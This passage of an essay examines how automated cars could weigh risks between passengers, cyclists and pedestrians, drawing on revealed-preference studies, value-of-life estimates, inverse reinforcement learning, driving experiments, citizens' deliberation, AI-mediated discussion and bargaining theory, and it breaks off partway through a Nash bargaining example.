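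Starr's evidence from mining had a similar problem. He related miners' accident rates to their whole wage, although miners would be paid something even for safe work. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for ordinary labour, the third-power relationship became nearly linear. They also questioned how Starr measured benefits. He valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person by estimating how much smaller the economy would be without it, but another reasonable method gave about $100.

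A more basic objection is that people may put up with a risk they think is too high. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested this in 1978 by directly asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic organisation) and their families. Each person judged either the benefits or the risks of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, then said how much safer each would have to be to be acceptable, or how much riskier it could acceptably be.

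Participants generally thought that current risks were too high, and the risks they perceived had little systematic relationship with the benefits. If society had already found the right balance, the two should have risen together. Only the levels of risk that participants said they would accept rose with the benefits. The results supported Starr's idea that people tolerate more risk for more benefit, but not his assumption that the present level of risk is the one they want. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* lists other factors that mattered besides benefit and voluntariness: familiarity, control, fairness, how well people understand the risk and whether it could kill many people at once.

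The 1978 sample was small and unusual, but Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the survey with 83 Americans recruited online, excluding eight who had not read the instructions. The ranking of the risks had hardly changed in almost 40 years. On average, participants thought that motor vehicles would have to be about five to eight times safer to be acceptable. That figure is uncertain, because the same table lists skiing as seven to twelve times too dangerous and smoking and handguns as about safe enough. These results are so odd that some rows may be in the wrong order.

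Someone can drive every day and still think driving is too dangerous. A commuter may have no bus or train to take, and she can't make the roads safer on her own. Her driving shows that she prefers the trip to staying at home, but not that she approves of how many people die on the roads. Starr's method is least useful when a new technology changes the options, because records of past choices can't show what people would have chosen if the new options had been available.

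### Should the value depend on age?

A VSL from wages also depends on what people can afford. In the estimates that Kniesner and Viscusi report, it rises from $6.1 million at age 18 to $14.3 million at 46, then falls to $9.4 million at 62. An 18-year-old has many more years to lose than a 46-year-old, but has less money and can't easily borrow against future earnings to pay for safety. If engineers turned these figures into weights, an 18-year-old's death would count for less than half as much as a 46-year-old's, even though visitors to the Moral Machine wanted cars to favour the young.

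The same problem arises between rich and poor. A poor worker who takes a dangerous job for a small bonus shows how badly he needs the money, and it would be perverse for a car to pass closer to him because of that. Kniesner and Viscusi support government agencies' usual practice of applying one average value to everyone. This avoids the problem, but the equal weights then come from a moral decision by the agencies, not from the wage data.

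Economists also can't use wages to estimate the value of life for children or most retired people. For children, they have instead studied how parents buy and use child seats. One study valued a young child's life at $1.4 million, and another at between $6.4 million and $11.5 million. These estimates differ too widely to help a regulator much in deciding how much weight to give a child's life.

The public can object when a government uses different values for different people, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) learned. In 2002, its analysis of Clear Skies, a proposal to cut air pollution from power plants, included an alternative to the main analysis in which the VSL for people over 70 was 63% of everyone else's. Reason's *Cost of Living* (2003) gives the values as $2.3 million for people over 70 and $3.7 million for everyone else. Opponents called the reduction the "senior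 death discount".

The discount mattered because most of the people cleaner air would save were old. According to Kniesner and Viscusi, who put the threshold at 65 instead of 70, people above that age made up 76% of the deaths the policy would prevent. Valuing their lives 37% less lowers the total value of the lives saved by about 28%. The EPA's estimate of total benefits fell much further, from $93 billion in the main analysis to $11 billion in the alternative. Most of that gap must have come from other assumptions, which were harder to understand and to be angry about than the discount.

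After older people objected at public hearings, Christine Todd Whitman, who ran the EPA, said in Baltimore, "EPA will not, I repeat, not, use age-adjusted analysis in decision making." The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors*, a statement by a critic of the discount, dates the announcement to 7 May 2003. Later that month, the White House office that reviews regulations told other agencies to stop using the discount.

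The EPA had taken the discount from a UK survey of what people said they would pay for safety, not from how they behaved, and not all of the survey's estimates were statistically significant. Better data might have given a more accurate figure for what older people would pay, but probably wouldn't have saved the policy. Someone of 75 may spend less on her own safety than she did at 50 and still deny that the government should count her death for less. Her spending reflects her budget and remaining years, so it doesn't show how she thinks the state should treat its citizens.

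However, many of the protesters were older people, who had the most to lose, so the protests don't show what the whole public thought about age. The median respondent in Cropper and colleagues' survey gave far more weight to saving the young. The protests do show that a sizeable group will fight a weighting that disadvantages it, which a regulator needs to know even if most people support the weighting.

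US regulators have repeatedly returned to adjusting the value of a life for age. In 2023, the EPA valued deaths from climate change in proportion to the years of life lost, which Kniesner and Viscusi calculate would give $12.6 million at age 40 but $2.8 million at 80. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, doubled the value for anyone under 18. Kniesner and Viscusi objected that surveys of parents gave mixed results and that the value would drop abruptly on a person's 18th birthday. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the commission withdrew the doubled value, effective 24 February 2026.

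### Inferring weights from manoeuvres

Driving offers more direct evidence than wages, because a driver who overtakes a cyclist is dividing risk between two people. Researchers can study such choices with inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies rewards and the software learns behaviour that earns them. In the inverse version, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell developed in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), the software looks for rewards or penalties that would explain observed behaviour.

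Suppose a driver overtaking a cyclist can leave one of three gaps. A wider gap protects the cyclist but takes the car closer to oncoming traffic. If the driver's own risk has a weight of 1 and the cyclist's risk has a weight of w, the total weighted risk of each gap is the driver's risk plus w times the cyclist's.

| Gap | Cyclist's risk | Driver's risk | Cost if w = 0.2 | Cost if w = 1 | Cost if w = 3 |
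|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 6 | 1 | 2.2 | 7 | 19 |
| 1.5 m | 3 | 2 | 2.6 | 5 | 11 |
| 2 m | 2 | 4 | 4.4 | 6 | 10 |

A driver with a w of 0.2 leaves 1 metre, one with a w of 1 leaves 1.5 metres, and one with a w of 3 leaves 2 metres. Conversely, a driver who always leaves 1.5 metres must have a w between 1/3 and 2. Observing the same driver on roads with different risks would narrow the range.

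Real drivers don't always do the same thing, so researchers usually assume that cheaper paths are more likely rather than certain. A common version is:

P(path) = e^(−k × cost of path) / sum of e^(−k × cost) over all the paths

This is the logit model from choice surveys, applied to paths instead of answers. The larger the number k is, the more consistently drivers take the path with the lowest cost. If k is 0, they choose at random.

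The computer has to estimate k and w together, which it can do if it sees drivers in different situations. Consider only drivers who leave either 1.5 or 2 metres. On the road in the table, the wider gap adds 2 units of risk to the driver and takes 1 from the cyclist, so it costs 2 − w more. On a busier road, it might add 4 units to the driver and still take 1 from the cyclist, so it costs 4 − w more. Suppose 62% of drivers leave the narrower gap on the first road and 82% do so on the second. The logarithms of the odds are about 0.5 and 1.5, which gives two equations:

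k × (2 − w) = 0.5

k × (4 − w) = 1.5

Subtracting the first from the second gives k = 0.5, so w = 1. These drivers behave as if the cyclist's life mattered as much as their own.

This inference assumes that the drivers know the risks. Suppose they believe that the wider gap removes only half a unit of risk from the cyclist, when it actually removes 1. The same behaviour then fits a w of 2, because they are giving double weight to a benefit they underestimate by half. Otway and Cohen made this point about accident statistics, which record the actual risks but not how people perceived them, and it applies equally to video of traffic. To separate values from mistakes, researchers would have to stop some of the drivers and ask how dangerous they thought each gap was.

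Drivers may also have reasons that the model leaves out. Someone who moves over to avoid a pothole looks considerate towards the cyclist, and someone who stays close because the road is narrow looks selfish. If the model has no term for potholes or road width, the computer will count their effect as part of the weight drivers give the cyclist.

### Selfish and considerate drivers

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how much people care about their own gains compared with other people's. Wilko Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used it to describe drivers who have to share the road, for example when one wants to merge in front of another. Each driver has an angle, φ, and tries to get as much as possible of:

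cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other driver's reward

At 0°, the driver cares only about their own reward. At 45°, the two rewards count equally, and at 90°, only the other driver's counts. A negative angle describes a competitive driver, who would give up some of their own reward to reduce the other driver's. At angle φ, the weight on the other driver's reward relative to the driver's own is sin φ / cos φ, or tan φ.

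Suppose letting a car merge would delay a driver by 2 seconds and save the other driver 5. If both drivers care only about time, the first should give way when 5 × sin φ is greater than 2 × cos φ, which happens when φ is above about 22° (tan φ > 0.4). A driver at 10° would close the gap, and one at 45° would open it.

Schwarting and colleagues treated the merge as a game in which each driver responds to what the other is likely to do. Their software estimates the angle from a driver's movements and uses it to predict what the driver will do next. They tested it in simulations of merging and of left turns across oncoming traffic, and on recordings of traffic on American highways. Taking the angle into account reduced errors in the predicted paths by 25%.

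That is good evidence that the angle captures something real about how people drive. But Schwarting and colleagues wanted to predict other drivers so that an automated car could fit in with them, not to find out how the car should weigh people's lives. The rewards in a merge are mostly about progress and comfort, and a driver who will give up two seconds for someone else may not be as willing to risk their own safety.

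The angle also reflects how drivers weigh themselves against other people, whereas a planner has to weigh a cyclist against a passenger without being either. If most drivers give themselves twice the weight of other people, copying them would build that selfishness into every car, including the others each driver meets on the road. People may accept this selfishness in one another as human nature and still not want a manufacturer to program it.

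### Drivers in virtual reality

Researchers can learn a lot about merging from recordings of traffic, but very little about choices between deaths. The United States has roughly one road death for every 100 million miles of driving, and few of the drivers in those crashes had time to choose who would be hit. Even a huge set of recordings will therefore contain almost no such choices. Researchers can instead use near misses, or measures such as the number of seconds left before a collision if nobody brakes or turns, but they then need to convert those seconds into risks of death. If they overestimate the danger to cyclists by a factor of two and get everything else right, they will conclude that drivers give cyclists' safety half as much weight as they actually do.

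Virtual reality lets researchers stage the missing choices. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017), Leon Sütfeld and colleagues had 105 people drive a simulated car with an obstacle in each of two lanes. The obstacles were drawn at random from people, animals and objects, and participants had to choose which one to hit. They had about four seconds to decide in some trials and about one second in others.

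A simple model described the choices well. It gave each kind of obstacle a single value and assumed that people tend to spare the one with the higher value. Participants chose less consistently when they had only one second to decide. Sütfeld and colleagues took this as an argument for letting software decide, since programmers have time to think. It is also an argument against copying what drivers do in emergencies, because rushed choices are a less reliable guide to their preferences.

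Lasse Faulhaber and colleagues used a similar method in *Human Decisions in Moral Dilemmas are Largely Described by Utilitarianism* (2019). Their 189 participants also had to choose a lane, but the obstacles were groups of people who varied in number and age. Some scenes had people on the pavement, and in others participants could sacrifice themselves. Participants mostly spared the larger group, and the other features had a limited influence. Faulhaber and colleagues concluded that every automated car should have the same compulsory ethical setting instead of one chosen by its owner.

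The results agree with surveys in which large majorities want cars to save more lives, so this preference doesn't seem to come from the survey format. But participants in both experiments still had to pick a victim, with no option to treat people alike, and the deaths were certain. The experiments therefore share most of the Moral Machine's weaknesses. Participants sat in a driver's seat, but nobody could be hurt, so the experiments also lack the main strength of real behaviour.

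### Reflexes and prejudice

On a real road, a driver may swerve before thinking. Goodall gives the example of a driver who puts herself in slight danger to avoid a pedestrian crossing illegally. The swerve is an ethical decision because she took on risk for someone to whom she owed no legal duty, but it may have been pure instinct. If so, any weight a computer infers from it describes her reflexes. Afterwards she might be proud of the swerve, or horrified to remember that her children were in the back. Programmers decide how an automated car should respond long before any emergency, so they have no reason to prefer her reflex to her considered view.

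Researchers could check fairly cheaply whether drivers endorse the trade-offs they make on the road. They could show drivers recordings of their own manoeuvres, explain how each one changed the risks, and ask whether an automated car should do the same. Where drivers said no, their behaviour would be a poor guide to how they want those risks weighed.

How people drive can also reflect racial bias. In *Racial bias in driver yielding behavior at crosswalks* (2015), Tara Goddard, Kimberly Kahn and Arlie Adkins had three black men and three white men, dressed alike, take turns crossing a street in Portland, Oregon, at a marked crossing without traffic lights. The researchers recorded how 173 drivers behaved in 88 attempts to cross. On average, twice as many cars passed the black men before one stopped, and the black men waited 32% longer than the white men.

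The study used only six pedestrians, so differences between these particular men could account for part of the gap, and it covered only one crossing in one city. But even if the bias is real and widespread, a method that treats behaviour as a record of values provides no grounds for rejecting it. Inverse reinforcement learning would infer that drivers give less weight to delaying or endangering black pedestrians, and a car that copied them would do the same.

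Removing race from the data might not be enough to keep drivers' prejudice out of the estimates. Suppose the engineers let the weight on pedestrians vary by street, because drivers behave differently near schools and in shopping areas. If drivers stop less often for black pedestrians, the computer will learn a lower weight on streets where many black people walk, even without data on race. The engineers could prevent this by fixing one weight for all pedestrians, but the drivers' prejudice would still lower that weight, and the engineers would have overruled the drivers' behaviour on moral grounds.

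### Real stakes

Defenders of revealed preferences can accept much of this and reply that what people say is a less reliable guide to their values. Otway and Cohen criticized Starr but saw an "obvious advantage" in studying real decisions, without the artificiality of a laboratory. A regulator who relied only on people's approval of cars that sacrifice their passengers would have greatly overestimated sales of those cars.

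Surveys about money also produce answers that people would struggle to stick to if they had to pay. Kniesner and Viscusi describe a survey about cancer from pesticides in food, in which parents put a higher value on reducing the risk to a child than to an adult. But the amount people said they would pay didn't depend on whether the cancer would begin soon or in 20 years, or on how many people lived in the household, although safer food for five people should be worth more than safer food for two. A shopper with a fixed budget has more reason to consider these differences.

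This is a good argument for using behaviour to set the trade between safety and time. Passengers bear both the delay and some of the danger, they make the choice often, and they will turn off or stop buying a system that gets it badly wrong. It is a weaker argument for using behaviour to decide how much weight each person's safety should get. The way drivers pass cyclists shows how much risk they are willing to impose on others, because the driver has only a few seconds and a small risk from oncoming traffic at stake, while most of the danger falls on the cyclist, who has no part in the decision.

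Researchers could study the cyclists instead, perhaps by recording how far they ride out of their way to avoid a busy road. A cyclist who adds five minutes to a journey for this reason gives up her own time to be safer, so her choice involves a real trade-off between time and safety. But people who gave up cycling because the traffic frightened them won't be in the data, and those who still cycle probably mind the danger least.

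## Letting citizens deliberate before they answer

Citizens in a deliberative forum discuss their reasons with one another before they answer. A driver overtaking a cyclist has a few seconds to decide how much room to leave, and a visitor to the Moral Machine could settle a dilemma with one click, in both cases without having to explain the decision to anyone. The organisers of a forum hope to learn what people think once they know the facts and have heard from others who would bear the risk.

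### From the invitation to the vote

Organisers usually start by writing to thousands of random addresses, and the great majority decline or never reply. If 10,000 people receive a letter and 400 say yes, the organisers might draw 100 of the 400 by lot so that the group has the right mix of ages, sexes and regions. The lottery stops anyone from hand-picking the members, but it can't correct for any difference in views between the 400 who volunteered and the 9,600 who didn't.

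Many organisers use quotas instead. For *What Type of Self-Driving Vehicle Do Citizens Imagine?*, researchers in five European countries recruited equal numbers of men and women, with a quarter of participants aged 18 to 34 and a quarter over 65. They also reserved a fifth of the places for people with health conditions, because automated vehicles might help those who have trouble getting around.

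The members read a briefing and question expert witnesses, some of whom should disagree with each other. Facilitators then lead discussions at small tables. At the end, the members vote or agree on a text, and the organisers record the reasons on each side.

The British government held a dialogue of this kind in 2018. As McCool (2019) reports in *CAV public acceptability dialogue*, 158 people in five places completed at least two of three workshops. Recruiters filled quotas and described the topic only as "the future of transport", to avoid attracting mainly people interested in self-driving cars. An oversight group commented on the briefing materials. Its members came from organisations such as Ford, Age UK, the road safety charity Brake and the walking and cycling charity Sustrans. Participants questioned specialists and voted on keypads at the end of each workshop, and some rode in a self-driving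 pod or a highly automated car.

Participants voted fairly positively on the technology, but in the discussions they dwelt on their worries. McCool suggests that people may have felt more strongly about voicing their concerns. A government that saw only the votes would have got a more positive impression than one that saw only the discussion notes, so organisers should publish both.

### What the public dialogues have covered

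Participants in the British dialogue cared most about whether the vehicles would be safe, who could afford them, whether disabled people could use them and who would be responsible for a crash. Some brought up the choice between an old person and a child, but the groups did not discuss such dilemmas at length. Many people were uncomfortable with programming cars to prioritise some lives over others, but engineers can't work out from this which weights to use instead.

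The French organisation Missions Publiques has held a much longer series of citizens' debates. According to Cerema's *Autonomous mobility and vehicles*, the series began on 27 January 2018 with more than 350 people in five French cities. Missions Publiques' *International Citizens' Dialogue on Driverless Mobility* describes a second round in 2019, in seventeen places across nine countries, and a third in 2020–21.

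Wiatrak and Mathieu (2019) report that citizens in Lille wanted driverless vehicles to fit in with walking and cycling, to give everyone access to the same service, and to be introduced under the local authority's leadership. They also wanted the discussion to continue beyond a single day. *Engaging citizens in driverless mobility* (Chng, Kong and colleagues, 2021) reports on dialogues in 15 cities, where people were optimistic about the technology and wanted governments to take an active lead in making it safe and fair. After the French debate, Missions Publiques (2019) likewise concluded that participants saw the technology as a political issue.

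These results would help a transport minister more than an engineer who needs a value for w, the cyclist's weight, because the organisers mostly asked citizens how driverless vehicles should fit into society.

A British study published in March 2026 came closer to a rule for the machine itself. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and the government wanted to know how people understood this phrase. For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), researchers held six workshops, one for drivers and one for non-drivers in each of Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle in Norfolk.

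Participants described careful driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a speed to suit the conditions, and rarely mentioned casualty figures. Many drivers thought that most people already drive carefully and competently, but many non-drivers said they felt unsafe on the road. When participants considered specific crashes, they often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. A regulator could turn their descriptions of careful driving into tests of how a vehicle behaves near a crossing or on a narrow lane. But two vehicles could pass those tests and still divide the remaining risk differently between a cyclist and a passenger.

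### Red lines for a self-driving bus

Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, asked about choices between road users to collect material for an ethical goal function, the kind of formula Gros and colleagues fitted to survey answers. They first ran an online survey about a self-driving city bus and analysed 1,502 responses. The table shows average agreement with five of the survey's statements, from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree).

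| The bus should... | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| not break the rules of the road to avoid holding up traffic | 7.68 |
| break the rules if that avoids a collision | 7.32 |
| take emergency action for a pedestrian who steps out, even if passengers risk injury | 6.96 |
| put its passengers first in an unavoidable collision with another vehicle | 5.23 |
| take more risks to catch up after a traffic jam | 3.39 |

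They then held two three-hour workshops in London, with 15 people in all. Another nine had agreed to take part but did not come. From the survey and workshops, the researchers drew up several "ethical red lines", including that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety, should not take risks to save time or money, and should protect all road users equally.

The discussions show what people meant by these rules and where they disagreed. In one scenario, the bus brakes hard to avoid an elderly pedestrian and throws its standing passengers off balance. One participant put the pedestrian first because she was more likely to be injured. Others didn't want the bus to treat people differently based on how vulnerable they were. When the researchers added a moped following too closely behind, one participant called people who break the law "fair game". Another wanted the bus to protect everyone,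 including people who cross the road stupidly. The red line about equal protection therefore had the support of a majority at most.

At the end, each participant ranked eight considerations. Nine ranked the safety of others above the safety of passengers, five did the reverse, and one gave them the same rank. One participant reasoned that people outside the bus had not chosen the risk. A poll would have recorded only the ranking, but a regulator who knows the reason can also see when the preference shouldn't apply. The reason doesn't hold against a child whose parents took her on board, and it holds only weakly against a passenger who has no other way to get to work.

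Workshop participants insisted that the bus must obey the rules of the road, whereas survey respondents wanted it to break them to avoid a collision. The difference in scenarios probably accounts for part of this apparent contradiction, because the workshop discussion started with a bus that was running late, and survey respondents also opposed breaking the rules to save time. But when the facilitators asked about moving past a red light to let an ambulance through, most participants in that discussion still preferred to obey the law, while survey respondents tended to favour making way. Reed and colleagues suggest that people may have understood the scenarios differently, and propose showing them simulations.

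### Getting numbers from a discussion

Participants expected the bus to be at least as safe as existing services, but when the facilitators asked how many deaths and serious injuries would be acceptable, nobody could name a number. The red lines are also hard to turn into numbers, because a bus that never took any risk to save time could never leave the depot. Participants saw this problem, and one pointed out that a bus that refused to edge out into a blocked junction would stay stuck there.

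Organisers can get numbers by asking citizens to vote on cases instead of principles. Suppose 60 citizens have discussed a rule that would save 100 cyclists a year but kill more car occupants. In a secret ballot, 50 support the rule if it kills 100 occupants, 34 if it kills 150, and 12 if it kills 200. A majority accepts 150 deaths but not 200, so the median member values one cyclist's life as much as the lives of between 1.5 and 2 car occupants. The organisers could hold the same ballot before and after the discussion to see whether this weight changes.

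If people's answers changed after deliberation, researchers would still need to find out why. The British *Great self-driving exploration* surveyed people before and after three weeks of deliberation, and again six months after the research. A second group rode in a self-driving vehicle but did not join the discussions. Comparing the two groups can help separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of the ride, though the groups may have differed from the start. The later survey can show whether the new opinions lasted.

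### Defending an answer to other people

A very small study in Finland illustrates how discussion can change views on whether cars should consider age. For his master's thesis, *Ethical autonomous vehicles*, Saarinen (2024) interviewed five people about five dilemmas, then brought them together for an online discussion that lasted a little over an hour. In the interviews, three wanted a car to spare a child rather than an elderly person. After the discussion, four of the five thought cars should ignore personal characteristics.

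Saarinen attributes the change mostly to one participant's argument that a car able to rank people would need a database that invaded their privacy, and that nobody could guarantee that discriminatory software wouldn't follow. Someone could accept this objection to building the system and still think that a child's death is worse, so the discussion may have changed what people wanted a manufacturer to do without changing how they valued the two lives.

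Saarinen concludes that people may favour ranking by age only when they don't have to defend it. One of the participants who favoured the child had suggested another explanation in his interview, that most people would make the same choice but find it hard to say so aloud. A secret ballot after the discussion would help show who had changed their minds and who had only stopped arguing. The study had only five participants, most of them chosen for having at least a bachelor's degree, so it can't show which explanation is more common.

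### Testing public attitudes against ethical theories

Even a careful discussion can end in a prejudiced result, so some philosophers want a further check. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, adapt an idea from John Rawls. In reflective equilibrium, a person compares her judgements about particular cases with her general principles and adjusts both until they fit together. In CREP, policymakers do something similar with the judgements of the public:

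1. They collect data on public attitudes and screen them. They exclude answers that depend on wording, order or passing mood, check that the sample represents the population, and compare what people say with what they do where they can.
2. Where feasible, citizens' juries or assemblies discuss the question. They clarify what people mean and which principles lie behind their answers.
3. A smaller group, which can include ethicists, lawyers, scientists and members of the public, compares the remaining attitudes with the main ethical theories. An attitude gains support with each theory that agrees with it.
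4. The group drops attitudes that all or most reasonable theories reject, however popular they are, and recommends a policy. The recommendation then goes through the normal democratic process.

Savulescu and colleagues want a policy that people with different theories can accept, whereas Rawls tried to find out which theory is correct.

Savulescu and colleagues try the procedure on data from the Moral Machine, using three theories. Utilitarians want the greatest total well-being. Contractualists, in the simplified form used here, choose from behind the veil of ignorance. Kantians, on the strict reading they consider, refuse to trade one person's rights for another's good. Savulescu and colleagues also consider disability, which the Moral Machine did not cover.

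| Feature | Utilitarians | Contractualists | Strict Kantians | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | save more | save more | don't trade lives off | strong claim to shape policy |
| Age | favour the young | probably favour the young if the gap is large | ignore it | open, perhaps count only large gaps |
| Sex | ignore it | ignore it | ignore it | reject it |
| Disability | depends on its effect on well-being | perhaps count only the most severe | ignore it | open, needs evidence |

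Their suggestion about age draws on an earlier study of which infants to save when intensive care is scarce. Participants favoured the infant who would live much longer, but tended to prefer a coin toss when the difference was small, such as 40 years against 41. A car that followed this pattern might spare a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old but treat a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old alike. Engineers would need to know how large the age gap must be before it matters, and how much extra weight the younger person then gets. In the same study, 107 of 109 participants chose to save five lives over one, and the other two wanted to toss a coin.

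Savulescu and colleagues do not apply the procedure to social status. Under its rules, a preference for people of high status should probably fail at the first step, because the Moral Machine's dilemmas and sliders gave different results. The preference would also be hard to justify at the third step, because a utilitarian might want to save a surgeon who will save others, but would be valuing her work rather than her rank.

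They trust the data on age too much, though. They treat the Moral Machine's results as robust, partly because drawings and written descriptions led to similar answers. But Bigman and Gray showed that the preference for the young depends heavily on which options people are given. Under CREP, policymakers should therefore have gone back for better data before consulting any theory.

The result also depends on which theories are included. If the researchers had added another theory that demands equal treatment, the theories would have split two to two on age. Counting theories also gives each one the same influence, however strong or weak its arguments. The researchers allow for weighting theories by how well they capture public views, but a popular prejudice could then regain some influence because the theory that supports it would get more weight.

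### Should these preferences count at all?

The philosopher John Harris would not begin this process at all. Savulescu and colleagues quote him as calling the Moral Machine's work "useless". He finds it outrageous that individuals or companies might decide who lives and dies, and that they might base the decision on preferences gathered in this way. On this view, a large majority for sparing the young gives a government no more reason to program cars that way than a large majority for sparing white people would.

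Savulescu and colleagues agree that a preference for one's own ethnic group should count for nothing, no matter how many people share it. But they give three reasons for still considering the public's views. First, no ethical theory is generally accepted, so a government that relied on theory alone would have to choose one, and might pick whichever suited it. Second, philosophers also rely on intuitions about cases, and experiments suggest that wording affects their intuitions too. Ignoring the public would therefore replace most people's intuitions with those of a small, unusual group. Third, in a democracy, public support for a policy is some reason to adopt it, though other reasons can outweigh it.

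This is a good reply to the claim that public preferences should have no influence, but it concedes a lot to Harris. In the worked example, all three theories reject sex as a factor, so public opinion makes no difference there. Age and disability remain open. The public's view helps to settle only the question of numbers, where it supports two of the theories against the third. Public opinion is mostly a tie-breaker in this procedure, which may disappoint people who expected a survey or an assembly to set the weights.

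### Who speaks and who writes the briefing

Discussion can distort people's views as well as inform them. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker had small groups discuss how to distribute income. When women were in the minority and the group decided by majority vote, they spoke for much less than their share of the time and had less influence. The gap disappeared when a group with few women had to decide unanimously, or when a group that voted by majority had many women. Organisers can therefore reduce the problem by choosing who sits at each table and which voting rule the group uses, as well as by training facilitators to draw out quiet members.

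People who already agree can also talk each other into more extreme positions. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie put residents of a liberal city and a conservative city in Colorado into separate small groups. Discussion made the liberal groups more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative. By contrast, for *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), James Fishkin and colleagues gave over 500 American voters balanced briefings and had them discuss policy in mixed groups with moderators. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the issues that had divided them most.

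This matters for the British study that put drivers and non-drivers in separate workshops. Non-drivers may have found it easier to say that they felt unsafe. But if the aim had been to agree on a weight for cyclists, each workshop might have come to favour its own side more strongly, and the drivers would not have heard from people who felt unsafe around them. Organisers could let each group meet alone first and then mix them.

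Briefings can change the outcome too. In the 2018 dialogue, specialists told some participants that the law already dealt with insurance and that manufacturers would bear much of the liability. Those participants then worried less about accountability, while people who had no such conversation stayed worried. This may be what a briefing should achieve, but a specialist who left out an important problem could have reassured them just as well.

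Organisers' partners often have a stake in the result. In the French debate, they included the insurer Allianz, Airbus, the transport operator Keolis and Forum Vies Mobiles, a think tank supported by the French railway company SNCF. Their involvement doesn't prove the briefing was biased, but it is a good reason to have cyclists' and pedestrians' groups check the materials too. A stronger test is to give randomly chosen tables briefings from different authors. If the tables then reach different conclusions, the organisers know the briefing affected the result.

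### Small groups and everyone else

A forum is a poor way to measure how many people hold a view. If 60 of 100 randomly selected members support a rule, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. With 15 members, it is about 25 points. Discussion makes the estimate less precise still, because people at the same table influence one another. Suppose 158 people sit at tables of eight, and the correlation between the answers of any two people at the same table is 0.2. Their answers are then only about as informative as those of 66 people who never met:

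158 / (1 + 7 × 0.2) ≈ 66

McCool therefore describes the findings of the British dialogue as illustrative rather than statistically representative. The 2026 study recommends testing the wording of the safety principles on a nationally representative sample. It seems sensible to have a small group work out the options and the reasons, and then use a large survey to find out how many people agree.

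The survey might well produce a different answer, because the rest of the public hasn't heard the evidence. In 2004, the Canadian province of British Columbia had 160 citizens, most of them chosen by lot, spend almost a year studying its voting system. They recommended a new one by 146 votes to 7. In a referendum the next year, about 58% of voters supported it, just short of the 60% the government required. In a second referendum in 2009, about 39% supported it.

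A regulator could face the same gap after a citizens' assembly on weights. An assembly that understood how a planner works might accept a slightly higher risk for passengers to protect cyclists, but buyers could still object when they read about it in the news. Before adopting the weights, the regulator could show a new random sample of people the assembly's main arguments on both sides, ask whether they accept the result, and ask those who don't which argument they reject.

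### Using AI to mediate

Skilled facilitators are expensive and can lead only a few tables at a time, so researchers have tried giving part of the job to software. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group wrote down an opinion on a public policy question. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members saw the statement with the best predicted support, criticised it and received a revised version.

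The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. After the process, members of a group often held more similar views. The results also held in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

A preference of 56% to 44% is modest, but even a draw would be impressive for a system that can serve thousands of groups at once. However, the participants didn't talk to one another, so the experiments don't show that software can replace a discussion. The system also didn't check whether people's claims were true, which a good expert witness would do.

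A statement about weights may also win broad support because it is vague. "All road users should be protected equally" would probably do well, even among people who want cars to do different things. Organisers could guard against this by attaching a few concrete cases to each draft. If members approve a statement but disagree about whether the car should move closer to the cyclist or to the truck, they agree on little more than its wording.

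Software can also play a smaller part by suggesting more considerate ways to phrase messages. In *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues tested an AI assistant that did this for Americans who disagreed about gun control. People could accept or ignore its suggestions, which improved the conversations without systematically changing anyone's views on policy. This is reassuring if the aim is to learn what people think without steering them. A mediator that drafts the final text could more easily influence what they say, so organisers should let members reject every draft and write their own.

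People may not want an AI mediator. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 Germans for *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025). Respondents were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and expected it to be of lower quality. Those with a more favourable view of AI were less put off. An AI-run forum about automated vehicles could therefore keep away the people most suspicious of letting machines make decisions about safety.

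## Negotiating the terms in commissions and regulation

Negotiators usually speak for others, such as carmakers, insurers, cyclists or a ministry, and can't accept even a good argument if it would do too much harm to whoever they represent. Members of a citizens' assembly speak for themselves and can change their minds when they hear a good argument. If the terms that negotiators agree on become law, carmakers have to obey them, whereas they can ignore a survey or an assembly's recommendations.

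The terms depend partly on what the parties value and partly on what each can do if the talks fail. A carmaker that dislikes a country's rules can sell its cars elsewhere, but people who walk to work in that country can't easily avoid its streets.

### Dividing ten units of risk

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash worked out what deal two rational parties would reach by bargaining. His solution is the deal that maximises the product of their gains, where a party's gain is how much better off it is with the deal than without one. He derived it from a few conditions, including that no other deal would be better for both parties and that parties in identical positions gain equally.

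Suppose passengers and pedestrians have to divide 10 units of risk. Without a deal, nobody can predict what the cars will do, so the passengers bear 8 units and the pedestrians 6. If a deal gives the passengers x units, they gain 8 − x. The pedestrians bear the other 10 − x, so they gain 6 − (10 − x), or x − 4. The product is:

(8 − x) × (x − 4)

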